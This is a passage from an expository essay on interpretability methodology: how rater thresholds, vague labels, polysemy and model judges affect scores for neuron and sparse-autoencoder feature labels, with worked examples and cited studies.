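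The same problem arises in text annotation, often with more at stake. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) cites a study in which people from the communities discussed in gang-related tweets judged aggression differently from graduate students. People with that experience are rare on general crowdsourcing platforms, so a majority vote would nearly always overrule them. Simulated raters may not restore the missing variety. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) gave the Kidd laboratory's similarity questions to ten small open language models, and none matched the diversity of people's concepts.

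One alternative is to keep a separate answer for each group of like-minded raters. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured how often each pair of annotators agreed, clustered the annotators by agreement, and trained models on the clusters' labels. Across 40 datasets in 18 languages, these models classified sentiment, emotion and hate speech better than models trained on majority votes. But the tests used majority-vote labels as the correct answers, so the improvement does not show that the models preserved minority views. Clustering by agreement can also group raters who share a threshold but not criteria, because two strict raters will often agree whatever they are looking for.

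Telling whether raters differ in their thresholds or their criteria requires many answers from the same people about the same items. In the Leuven analysis, 250 people judged all 24 items in each category. Studies of feature labels usually have only a handful of raters per input, and different people may rate different inputs. Publishing each rater's answers with an anonymous identifier would at least let others look for reversals like the one between hiking and darts.

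A researcher who finds such a reversal can replace "sports" with two narrower labels, such as "physically demanding activities" and "competitive games with rules", and score each separately. Raters would then know which criterion to apply, though they could still disagree about whether hiking is demanding enough.

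## Telling a polysemantic unit from a vague label

When raters reject three in ten of the inputs that activate a unit labeled "sports", the label may be vague, the raters may have different criteria, or the unit may be polysemantic. Recall can be identical in all three cases, but which inputs are rejected, and by how many raters, should differ. Replacing "sports" with two narrower labels helps if raters understand the word differently, but not if the unit also responds to something unrelated to sport.

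### Three units with the same recall

Suppose three units are labeled "sports". Each is active on ten texts, and ten raters judge whether the label fits each text. This gives 100 judgments per unit, 70 of which are yes. The table lists the subjects of the texts from highest to lowest activation, with the number of yes votes.

| Rank by activation | Vague label | Two themes | Two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
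| 1 | Tennis, 10 | Tennis, 10 | Tennis, 10 |
| 2 | Football, 10 | Sourdough bread, 0 | Football, 10 |
| 3 | Swimming, 10 | Football, 10 | Swimming, 10 |
| 4 | Fencing, 9 | Rugby, 10 | Rowing, 10 |
| 5 | Golf, 8 | Swimming, 10 | Hiking, 4 |
| 6 | Bowling, 7 | Birthday cake, 1 | Jogging, 4 |
| 7 | Darts, 6 | Rowing, 10 | Aerobics, 4 |
| 8 | Hiking, 5 | Boxing, 10 | Darts, 6 |
| 9 | Chess, 4 | Scones, 0 | Billiards, 6 |
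| 10 | Crosswords, 1 | Fencing, 9 | Chess, 6 |

In every column, exactly seven of the ten texts get a yes from more than half the raters, so a majority vote gives a recall of 0.7 for all three units.

The unit with the vague label responds most strongly to the clearest examples of sports. The share of yes votes falls smoothly as activation falls, and raters disagree about the same texts with mid-range activations. The threshold model predicts this pattern if activation rises with similarity to a typical sport.

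The two-theme unit responds to sport and to baking. Its raters hardly disagree. Nearly all of them reject the same three texts, which share a subject, and one of those texts has the second-highest activation.

In the last column, six raters look for rules and four look for physical effort. Raters accept darts or hiking but never both, so the two groups cannot share one ordering of the texts. This unit responds to effort, so hiking activates it more than darts does despite getting fewer votes.

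Agreement between raters is enough to identify the two-theme unit. Fleiss's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is 0.90 for that unit, 0.32 for the vague label and 0.24 for the two criteria. Even with only three of the ten raters, drawn at random for each text, the votes would be unanimous on about 9.4 of the ten texts for the two-theme unit, but on only 5.7 for the vague label and 5.2 for the two criteria. With one rater per text, a researcher would expect seven yes answers in all three cases and could not tell them apart. Telling a vague label from different criteria still requires the same people to judge all the texts.

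These patterns are predictions, and real units can combine them. If a polysemantic unit also has a vague label, raters would unanimously reject some examples and split on others. A label that is too narrow can also make a unit look polysemantic. If a unit responds to sport in general but is labeled "ball games", raters would unanimously reject swimming and rowing, and because both involve water, they could be mistaken for a second meaning.

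A vague label and a polysemantic unit need different fixes. A definition of sport would settle whether hiking and chess count. Sourdough would not fit any definition of sport, so the two-theme unit needs a label such as "sports or baking". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) proposes a framework for describing a single feature with several concepts.

### Counting the themes in a unit's top images

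Researchers can avoid the vagueness of a label by not showing it to raters. In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) showed online workers the 20 image patches that most strongly activated a neuron in an image classifier. The workers said whether they saw one theme, two, three or more, or no common theme.

Each worker completed 28 tasks, each with two grids of images. One grid was a control, which showed either images from a single neuron with a clear theme or a mixture of images from two such neurons. The researchers discarded results with less than 72 per cent accuracy on the controls, which left 85 of the 108 results.

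Dreyer and colleagues then compared people's answers with an automatic measure of polysemanticity. A separate vision model converts each image into a list of numbers representing its content, and a clustering program sorts the images into two groups. The measure is 1 minus the similarity between the groups, so it is high when they have little in common. They report correlations above 0.74 between their measures and people's judgments, across separate studies of polysemanticity, clarity and similarity. For polysemanticity, comparing the two groups predicted people's answers better than averaging the similarity of all the images.

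People can therefore often recognise a two-theme unit without a label. But about a fifth of the results failed the controls, even though the researchers had chosen neurons with clear themes for those controls. Ordinary neurons are presumably harder to judge.

Different patterns of answers can also produce the same score. An answer of "one" counts as 0, "two" or "three or more" as 1, and "no common theme" as 0.5. If all ten raters see no common theme in a grid, its average is 0.5, which suggests that the images are incoherent or the theme is very abstract. The average is also 0.5 if five raters see one theme and five see two, which suggests that they disagree about how to count. The study also used only the top 20 images, so it cannot show whether a category fades out at lower activations.

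Any automatic measure that sorts images into two groups will find two groups even for a unit that responds only to sport, perhaps by separating ball games from water sports. Gupta and Kumar (2025) address this in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* by calibrating their index against a null baseline. The index multiplies measures of how well the clusters separate, how well they match labelled categories, and how much they differ in meaning. In ResNet-50, an image model, neurons in later layers scored substantially higher than those in earlier ones.

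Some real units look like the invented two-theme unit. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a neuron in the fifth layer of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The texts that activate it form several well-separated clusters, each with a consistent meaning or structure. This is a single example, and it does not show how raters would vote on a label for the neuron.

Researchers also disagree about which units are more polysemantic. Filus and Pokuciński (2026), in *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, note that the field has no consensus on how to define or measure the opposite property, monosemanticity. They score a unit by how many other features its activating inputs share. An older score is the average similarity between those inputs, as measured by a vision model.

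The two scores ranked two units in opposite order. One unit responds to islands and musical instruments, and the other responds to animals, textures, boats and food. The new score was 0.12 for the islands and instruments unit and 0.05 for the broader mixture. The older score was about 0.3 for both, but slightly higher for the broader mixture. Most people would call both units polysemantic, so the scores differ on how polysemantic each one is. That difference matters to a researcher who uses such a score to decide which units to discard.

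### Cats and dogs, or mammals

Anyone counting themes also has to decide how broad a theme can be. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. The unit responds to one concept if concepts are broad groups such as mammals, and to more than one if they are species, so two raters could agree about every image and still give different counts.

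Dravid and colleagues studied neurons whose activations recur across independently trained models. They asked GPT-5.4 whether one coherent visual feature explained each neuron's top 20 images. The instructions let a texture or a hard-to-name abstract pattern count as one feature, which favours the answer "one". The researchers treat the results as suitable for comparing groups of neurons and do not claim to have settled what monosemanticity is.

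GPT-5.4 judged fewer neurons monosemantic as the number of images it was given rose from 2 to 50, although the rate began to level off at about 20. One reason may be that a small sample can miss a theme. If three in ten of a unit's top images belong to a second theme, a random sample of two will miss it 49 per cent of the time, but a sample of 20 almost never will. If only one image in twenty belongs to the second theme, a sample of 20 will miss it 36 per cent of the time. A larger sample also includes images with lower activations, so some of the decline could come from borderline members of a single theme.

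Inputs that don't activate the unit can help to choose how general a label should be, because they lower the precision of a label that is too broad. If a unit is active on cats and dogs but not on other mammals, "cats or dogs" will have higher precision than "mammals". This identifies the better label, but not whether "cats or dogs" is one concept or two.

The test works only if a researcher deliberately includes horses and whales. Dravid and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to predict which of ten new images would activate a neuron, and it was right 79 per cent of the time. Five of the images had the next-highest activations, and the other five were chosen at random from the lower half. A horse would have appeared among them only by chance, so good predictions are weak evidence that GPT-5.4 had found the right level.

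The level also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a "San Francisco" feature in an autoencoder with one million features. This feature corresponds to two features in an autoencoder with four million, and to eleven in one with 34 million. The study also tested five features with descriptions related to coffee, with ten words matching each description. The responses spread across all the coffee terms rather than being strongest for each feature's own words, which suggested that the features belonged to a single cluster. The label "coffee" might fit such features better than the finer descriptions.

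Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, define a concept as a set of inputs, so the inputs that activate a neuron form a concept whether or not people have a word for it. One neuron in their illustration activates for both tigers and cars. It is polysemantic relative to English, which has separate words for the two. They also cite Cammarata (2026), who argues that many seemingly polysemantic neurons detect one coherent pattern.

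The lack of a common word for what a unit responds to is weak evidence that the unit is polysemantic. A neuron that responds to tigers and cars might be detecting glossy orange surfaces, and the label "glossy orange surfaces" could score well. But if every set of inputs counts as one concept, a unit can be polysemantic only relative to a vocabulary, and the term no longer identifies a problem inside the network. The claim that a unit responds to one pattern is more informative if the pattern predicts the unit's response to new inputs, such as glossy orange kettles. If the unit doesn't respond to them, "tigers or cars" remains the better description.

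### One word with two meanings

An ambiguous word can also make a unit look polysemantic. Suppose a unit is active on texts about tennis courts, basketball courts and courts of law. It may simply respond to the word "court", but raters who see the label "sports" would reject the legal texts almost unanimously. Those texts share a theme and may have high activations, as in the two-theme column.

Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, measured how often this kind of explanation applies. They used 407 words with several meanings, such as "bank", in sentences that human annotators had already tagged with the meaning. They compared neuron activations for four kinds of sentence pairs:

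| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | Two sentences about a financial bank | A financial bank and a river bank |
| Different word | A bank and a lender | A bank and something unrelated |

In all nine language models, which had between 110 million and 70 billion parameters, activations were more similar for the same word with different meanings (a financial bank and a river bank) than for different words with the same meaning (a bank and a lender). The average similarities in the largest model were 0.117 and 0.076, respectively. If neurons mostly responded to meaning, the second pair should have been more similar. The effect weakened in later layers, where the network has had more opportunity to use the context.

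Even in sparse autoencoders, between 18 and 36 per cent of the features active on the tested words, which had two meanings, responded about equally to both. Among neurons that a standard measure flagged as polysemantic, about 57 per cent of pairs of activating inputs shared a word.

The 57 per cent figure applies only to texts selected for ambiguous words, and Ait Hou and Hwa warn against reading it as a general rate. When they corrected the standard measure to account for neurons that reliably detect a word, only 6.5 to 10.4 per cent of the GPT-2 neurons previously flagged as polysemantic no longer counted as such. They describe the correction as conservative, so the true share could be higher.

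A feature's equal response to two meanings of a word is also weaker evidence that it detects the word than Ait Hou and Hwa suggest. Their main example is a feature that responds to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", without distinguishing their meanings, and they conclude that it encodes the form of words. But a feature that responds to 232 unrelated words does not detect any one of them. This one is active on 47.5 per cent of all inputs, so it could be tracking something that most texts have in common.

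A researcher can test the "court" unit on texts about judges and trials, some with the word "court" and some without it. If only the texts with the word activate the unit, the label should be "the word 'court'". If the others activate it too, the unit responds to law as well as sport. The label "sports" is wrong in either case, but only the second result would show that the unit combines two subjects.

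### Weak responses to other landmarks

The smooth fall in the vague-label column depends on the assumption that clearer members of a category produce higher activations in the network. An early result from large sparse autoencoders seemed to fit this. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. One feature's highest activations were almost all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but it also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and other monuments.

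The researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the descriptions of four features matched texts that activated them, using about 1,000 texts per feature. A score of 0 meant the description had nothing to do with the text, and a 3 meant it cleanly identified the activating words. The descriptions matched texts with strong activations very well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. The researchers chose these four features because they were easy to interpret, so the pattern may be less clear for other features.

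Templeton and colleagues offered several explanations and did not choose between them. Each suggests a different result if human raters judged the weakly activating texts:

| Explanation | Likely judgments of weakly activating texts |
|---|---|
| Activation reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present | Split votes on unclear references to the bridge |
| Central examples activate the feature strongly and related ideas weakly | Unanimous rejection of related landmarks |
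| The autoencoder separates features imperfectly, or features interfere with one another | Unanimous rejection of texts on mixed subjects |
| The description is slightly wrong | Rejection of texts that would all fit a better description |

An average rating on the 0-to-3 scale cannot distinguish these results. It falls in the same way whether all the weakly activating texts are loosely related to the bridge, or half are about the bridge and half are unrelated to it.

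The label "Golden Gate Bridge" is not vague, even if the unit also responds more weakly to other landmarks such as Alcatraz. Raters would all agree that Alcatraz is not the Golden Gate Bridge, much as many people refuse to call orange juice a fruit despite the close association. So a unit's response can be graded even when membership in the category is yes or no. For the label "sports", by contrast, darts could both activate the unit weakly and divide the raters.

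The bridge feature would also look somewhat polysemantic if we considered only the rejections, because the rejected texts share a theme. But these texts activate the feature weakly and are closely related to the bridge, which is evidence against polysemanticity. A unit that responded as strongly to bread as to the bridge would be a much clearer example of polysemanticity. Templeton and colleagues doubted that very weak activations mean much, and found that setting them to zero could make features more specific without greatly harming the autoencoder's reconstruction.

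*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that activations follow typicality. It reports that the internal states of language models group items into categories much as people do, but do not reliably reflect which members people find more typical. A model may clearly separate birds from furniture without placing robins closer to the centre of the birds than penguins. The finding concerns the network's internal state as a whole, so a single unit might still follow typicality. But if most units do not, a vague label will often produce split votes across the whole range of activation, and the lack of a smooth fall would not be evidence that a unit is polysemantic.

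### Inactive on texts that seem to fit

A unit can also fail to activate on inputs that people would say fit its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that already activate it. This is close to recall, the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit, but it uses examples instead of a label, so a vague or mistaken label cannot lower the result.

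For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short texts that activated it and had a language model write ten more like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In an autoencoder with about a million features, 1,347 of the tested features scored at least 0.9 on an automated evaluation of interpretability. Of these, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. Most features did much better, but even when the texts that activate a feature share a clear theme, the feature may not respond to other texts on that theme.

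The new texts might have been poor imitations, so people compared 102 texts with examples that activated the feature. They did not know which texts were new, which were genuine activating texts and which belonged to other features. They rated 79 per cent of the 62 new texts that had failed to activate a feature as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of 24 genuine activating texts. With so few genuine texts, the standard error of the difference is about nine percentage points, so the true difference could still be moderate. But they rated only one of the 62 texts "unrelated", which is good evidence that most were reasonable imitations.

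They might still have been atypical members of the category. A feature for sports could respond to football and rugby but not to darts, even if everyone agreed that darts is a sport. The ratings do not measure typicality, because people judged how similar a text was to a set of examples. Someone who sees several texts about sports may call another text indistinguishable from them because it is also about a sport, without considering how typical it is.

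The high ratings count against atypicality as the main explanation. A clearly atypical text should more often have received the next rating down, "closely related". If the atypical texts were exactly the texts rated below the top, atypicality would explain about a fifth of the failures. The real share could be smaller, because genuine activating texts were rated below the top nearly as often. These ratings covered only features with high interpretability scores, and features with vaguer themes could behave differently.

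Feature absorption is another possible cause. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few features at once, so a general feature may stay inactive when a more specific one is active. For example, a feature for mathematics may not respond to a text about algebra if algebra has its own feature. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in autoencoders with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. This decline is consistent with more specific features taking over parts of a general theme, but the researchers did not test whether absorption caused it.

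Atypicality and absorption would lead the "sports" unit to miss different texts. If atypicality is the cause, the unit should miss darts and hiking more often than tennis. Under absorption, it could miss even tennis, the most typical sport on the list, because tennis has a feature of its own. To tell the two apart, a researcher could ask one group of people whether each missed text fits the label and another group how typical it is, then check whether a narrower feature was active on those texts.

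## Whether model judges draw the line where people do

A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, so asking people about every missed text would be slow. Studies that rely on manual inspection often cover only about a hundred features. Researchers therefore leave most judgments to language models, which often write the labels too. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes this as a self-referential loop with minimal human oversight. Researchers usually justify using a model judge by showing that it agrees with people, but most of that agreement may come from texts that nobody would argue about.

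### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, treat a label as a classifier that should separate texts that activate a unit from texts that don't. In a task called detection, a language model reads the label and a text and answers whether the text activates the unit. In another, called fuzzing, some words in the text are marked, and the model answers whether the marked words are the active ones. In both tasks, the network's activations determine the right answer.

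A label can score well in one task and badly in the other. Suppose a unit is active on the word "the", but only in texts about sport, and its label is "the word 'the'". A judge will do well at fuzzing, because it can easily tell whether the marks are on "the", but badly at detection, because nearly every text where the unit is inactive also contains the word.

Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of active texts that the judge accepts and the share of inactive texts that it rejects. The strict and lenient raters from the earlier "sports" example had recalls of 0.25 and 1, and both rejected the inactive text, so their balanced accuracies are 0.625 and 1. A model judge also has a threshold, and the score depends on that threshold in the same way.

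### Comparisons between models and people

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how autoencoders split concepts across features, compared its judge, GPT-5-mini, with three human annotators. For each of 30 features, the annotators read texts that activated it, wrote their own label, and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate it, making 450 predictions each. On average, 97.3 per cent of an annotator's predictions matched the model's. The features' scores agreed less well, with correlations averaging 0.74 and ranging from 0.63 to 0.86.

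The two figures are compatible. The three people differed from the model on 10, 15 and 11 texts. Each feature's score rests on only 15 texts, so a single different answer changes it by almost 7 percentage points. GPT-5-mini's scores in the main experiments averaged about 0.92, and when most scores are close to the maximum, a few such changes can easily reorder them. The people and the model also used different labels, which may explain some of the differences.

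The study also gives some reason to trust the judge. A score of 0.92 means that the model was wrong on about 8 per cent of texts, or 36 out of 450 if the 30 features were typical. Each person disagreed with the model on only about 12 texts, so they must have made at least 24 of the same mistakes. Those mistakes probably came from units that behaved unexpectedly, not from a peculiarity of the model.

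However, most of the texts seem to have been easy. The published example has the label "words describing round or circular shapes", followed by a list of such words. Five of its 15 texts mention something round or circular, and nine have nothing to do with shape. The only difficult one mentions "the eleventh round" of a competition, which uses a word on the list but doesn't describe a shape. A judge who asks whether the text fits the label should say no, while one who guesses that the unit responds to the word itself might say yes. Both the people and the model had instructions not to interpret the label too specifically, which pushed them towards the same lenient threshold.

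*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could replace a human annotator. For each of 100 features, three graduate students and the model read a label and three sets of generated texts, then tried to pick the set that matched the label. One set came from amplifying the feature and the other two from amplifying random features. The researchers used a test from Calderon and colleagues that leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining people about as often as that person does, with an allowance of 0.15. The model passed against all three students (p = 0.03). But the task didn't require the judges to draw a boundary, since a judge could match a sports label to the texts with the most tennis in them without deciding whether chess is a sport.

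There is less evidence for images. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to study two features, one for branches and one for water, describe each, and then predict its activation, as 0, 1 or 2, in each of 16 squares of new images. Sixteen people gave usable answers. A language model did the same task from written captions of the squares. Over 14 images, people's scores and the model's correlated at 0.62, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87, so the true relationship could be weak or strong. People also differed a good deal from one another. For water, their scores averaged 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.31.

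A model judge can agree closely with people and still disagree with another model, so the choice of judge matters. *From Input to Output* (2026) compared an automatic system, which used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as its judge, with two human annotators in deciding whether the descriptions of 40 features passed. The system agreed with one annotator on 95 per cent of features and with the other on 92.5 per cent, and the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5 per cent. But when GPT-5.6-Sol replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a sample of 250 features, the two models agreed on only 80.4 per cent of pass-or-fail decisions. The samples differed, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

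### What 97.5 per cent agreement can hide

Suppose two judges decide whether each of 1,000 texts fits the label "sports". Of these, 850 are clearly not about sport and leave the unit inactive, and 100 are clearly about sport and activate it. The other 50 are borderline texts about activities such as darts and chess, and also activate it. The judges agree on all 950 clear texts.

If each judge independently accepts a random half of the borderline texts, they will agree on about 25 of them. Their overall agreement is then about 975 out of 1,000, or 97.5 per cent. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two raters after correcting for chance, is still high at 0.89.

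| Answers on the 50 borderline texts | Overall agreement | Recall, first judge | Recall, second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each judge accepts a random half | 97.5% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| The first accepts all, the second none | 95% | 1 | 0.67 |

The second row is worse for the score, even though overall agreement is still 95 per cent, because a consistent difference in threshold does not cancel out in recall as random differences largely do. A validation study that reports only overall agreement therefore cannot rule out that the model judge rejects every borderline case people accept.

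Jin and colleagues' result is compatible with either account. The 12 answers out of 450 that differed could be occasional slips by people who share the model's boundaries. The same number would also be expected if 24 of the texts were borderline and agreement on those was no better than chance. Telling the two accounts apart requires knowing which texts the answers differed on and how other people judged those texts.

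### Agreement on contested items

Some studies outside interpretability separate clear items from contested ones. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. A model judge giving yes-or-no answers scored 0.93 on those items, 0.80 where a majority agreed, and 0.755 where only a plurality did.

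The drop does not show that the model is a worse judge than a person. If a panel splits three to two, a randomly chosen member is on the majority side only 60 per cent of the time. A fairer test compares the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) does this for the meanings of words in sentences. With fine distinctions between meanings, kappa was 0.60 between two experts but 0.55 between a model and an expert. The models fell within the experts' range of disagreement only after the researchers merged similar meanings into broader ones.

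Borderline cases can also inflate a model's apparent error rate. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) examined 442 answers that counted as model errors and found that 205 of them concerned borderline expressions. When the researchers relabeled the items, they chose a different label from the original for 44 per cent of the borderline items but only 2.5 per cent of the others. They did not examine the answers that counted as correct, so the study cannot show how often models and people agree on borderline cases.

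A model judge can also draw the line in the wrong place when people largely agree on where it belongs. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) identified 65 concepts that written descriptions could convey to models only up to a limit. Earlier studies had measured human agreement on 37 of them, and people agreed moderately or highly on 76 per cent of those.

### Test items that give away the answer

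Another reason high fuzzing scores are weak evidence of shared boundaries is that the position of the marks can differ between active and inactive texts. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 1,001 fuzzing runs on 500 random features of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The runs were stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Each active text was an extract of 17 tokens (words or parts of words), cut so that the strongest activation was usually on the ninth. The marks on active texts therefore nearly always included the ninth token, while those on inactive texts almost never did.

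Answering yes whenever the ninth token had a mark, without using the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had scored the labels. A rule based only on the number of marks reached 0.969, since inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9. The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program's code, guessing which version had produced them. If the marks on inactive texts had been in random positions, the ninth-token rule would have scored 0.88.

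There is little sign that the models used the position of the marks. For each of three models, Chen found eleven active texts with no mark on the ninth token. The models accepted nine, nine and ten of them, although the rule would have rejected them all. The models also rejected all five inactive texts that had a mark there. This sample is very small. The models may have used the number of marks, since they tended to score higher on features where counting marks worked well.

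In a separate test, a commercial model called Jev predicted activations both on the stored extracts and on ordinary passages without the position cue. Its scores were higher on the extracts, but the 49 features ranked similarly on both sets, with a correlation of 0.73. Jev was clearly using the labels, since its predictions on the ordinary passages correlated with the true activations at 0.331 with the right labels and only 0.013 with shuffled ones.

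A shuffled label is a good control for whether a judge uses the label at all, but it shows little about where the judge draws the line, because a judge with only a rough idea of sport will still do much better with the label "sports" than with a random one. The texts in detection have no marks to give the judge cues, but randomly chosen inactive texts still seldom include a borderline case. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variation in automatic scores, which is another reason to publish the test items along with the score.

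### Typicality in language models

To decide as people do under the threshold model, a model judge needs a similar sense of which members of a category are typical. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (Misra and Rayz, 2021), an early test with mixed results, tested whether a language model would infer "it is warm" from a temperature. For a living room at 70 degrees, with no unit given, the model assigned a probability of 0.93 to "cool", 0.90 to "warm" and 0.71 to "hot". Its answers generally changed gradually with temperature, but at 50°C it leaned more towards "cold" than "hot".

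*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the internal representations of more than 40 models with classic human data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, covering 1,049 items in 34 categories. The models grouped items into categories roughly as people do, scoring about 0.55 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. To test typicality, the paper measured how close each item's representation was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2.

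Other studies are more favourable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations from Llama 3 to predict people's similarity judgments, categories and graded ratings of features. When people chose the odd one out of three objects, the accuracy of the predictions was below the ceiling of about 68 per cent set by agreement between people. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) used directions inside models to predict what share of people would call an event probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable.

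The findings may conflict partly because the methods differ. Shani and colleagues measured the distance between an item and a category name, while *Is This Just Fantasy?* fitted a statistical model to people's answers. A network could contain information about typicality that simple distances do not capture. Neither method shows whether a judge uses that information when it answers yes or no. Shani and colleagues also needed access to the models' internals, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which researchers can use as judges.

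Tests of model outputs suggest that models have most trouble with small differences in typicality. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Italian speakers named members of everyday categories, and the researchers checked whether models favoured the member of a pair that people named more readily. The best model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, did almost 20 per cent better when the difference between the two members was large than when it was small. *Hey, guess what* (2026) compared people's judgments of which everyday events are typical with those of 28 combinations of models and prompts. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning exceeded a kappa of 0.4 on both kinds of question, scoring 0.43 and 0.51. Models may therefore correctly judge that tennis is a more typical sport than chess and still be unreliable about whether darts is more typical than hiking.

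### Predicting a split vote

A single model judge gives one answer per text, even when people would split, and asking it repeatedly shows only whether it is consistent. If it accepts chess as a sport ten times out of ten, ten people might still disagree. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), 12 people and several model judges rated 24 explanations of software failures. On three of the four criteria, the models' repeated ratings were nearly unanimous, while people agreed less. On the fourth, brevity, people were never unanimous.

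A researcher can ask a model directly what share of people would say yes, or ask it several times for the most likely human answer and count the results. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared the two methods on hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers, using ten repeats for the second. On items where at least a third of the annotators were in the minority, asking for the share came closer to the real split in 98 per cent of comparisons. Asking repeatedly was usually better at predicting the majority's answer, so the best method depends on whether a score needs that answer or the share.

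Models trained to reason on problems with a single correct answer gave better estimates than their ordinary counterparts in only 18 per cent of comparisons on the contested items. But asking the ordinary models to think step by step improved their estimates in 70 per cent. These percentages show how often one estimate was better than another, not how accurate the estimates were, and newer models may do better. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025), a study of metaphors, adds that models approximate an average participant from a certain demographic group, not the variation between people.

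A researcher could use the Princeton data to test a judge for feature labels more directly, by asking it what share of people would accept each item and comparing its answers with the students' votes on the borderline items. The correlation of 0.85 between typicality ratings and those votes sets a demanding standard. But the results were published in 1978 and a model may have encountered them in training, so new items with new human votes would make a better test.

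## How exact a score built on yes-or-no judgments can be

A model judge that matched people perfectly would still have the limits of human votes. A score's exactness is how closely it measures the quality of a label, given the judgments behind it. Rare categories, unsettled borderline cases, the placement of the line between yes and no, and changes of mind all make a score less exact. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate the size of these effects.

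### Rare categories and false yeses

Suppose a unit is active on every input that really fits its label and on no others. The category has a prevalence of 1 per cent, so 100 of 10,000 inputs fit. Raters misjudge 13 per cent of the inputs that fit and 13 per cent of those that don't, the rate that Oikarinen and colleagues first measured on neurons with clear concepts.

A single rater will say yes to 87 of the 100 inputs that fit, so recall is 0.87. The rater will also mistakenly say yes to 1,287 of the other 9,900 inputs. Only 87 of the 1,374 accepted inputs activate the unit, so precision is 0.06, and the label's score is very low even though no better label exists.

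If π is the prevalence, r the share of true members that raters accept and f the share of non-members that they accept, the precision of a perfect unit is:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With the same raters, precision would be 0.87 at a prevalence of 50 per cent and 0.43 at 10 per cent. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), a review by statisticians, states more generally that equal false-positive and false-negative rates cause more bias as the classes become less balanced.

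Adding raters greatly reduces errors if the raters' mistakes are independent. The majority vote of three raters is wrong on 4.6 per cent of inputs, and that of nine raters on 0.3 per cent.

| Raters per input | Recall | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.88 |

Recall is nearly right even with the fewest raters, but precision is still well below 1 with nine. False yeses also distort correlation, one of the metrics that passed the sanity tests for overly broad and narrow labels.

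Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect of prevalence on real data. They used a program that scanned stock futures prices for sudden moves and recorded each one as an economic announcement. Official calendars showed which announcements had really happened. The program searched three sets of dates, in which 100, 82 and 10.5 per cent of the candidates were real. Of its detections, 100, 91 and 18.3 per cent were real, respectively. The formula predicted 17.7 per cent for the third set, whereas averaging the first two results would have given about 95.5 per cent.

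Huang and colleagues conclude that a test on mostly genuine cases provides almost no information about the false-positive rate. The same applies to raters who see only a unit's top inputs. If nearly all of those inputs fit the label, the raters have few chances to say yes wrongly, so their accuracy on them does not show how accurate they would be on thousands of inactive inputs.

### Correcting for known error rates

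If a researcher knows r and f, they can work backwards from the observed share of yes answers to the true prevalence. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the social media company Pinterest uses this calculation, called the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (observed share of yeses − f) / (r − f)

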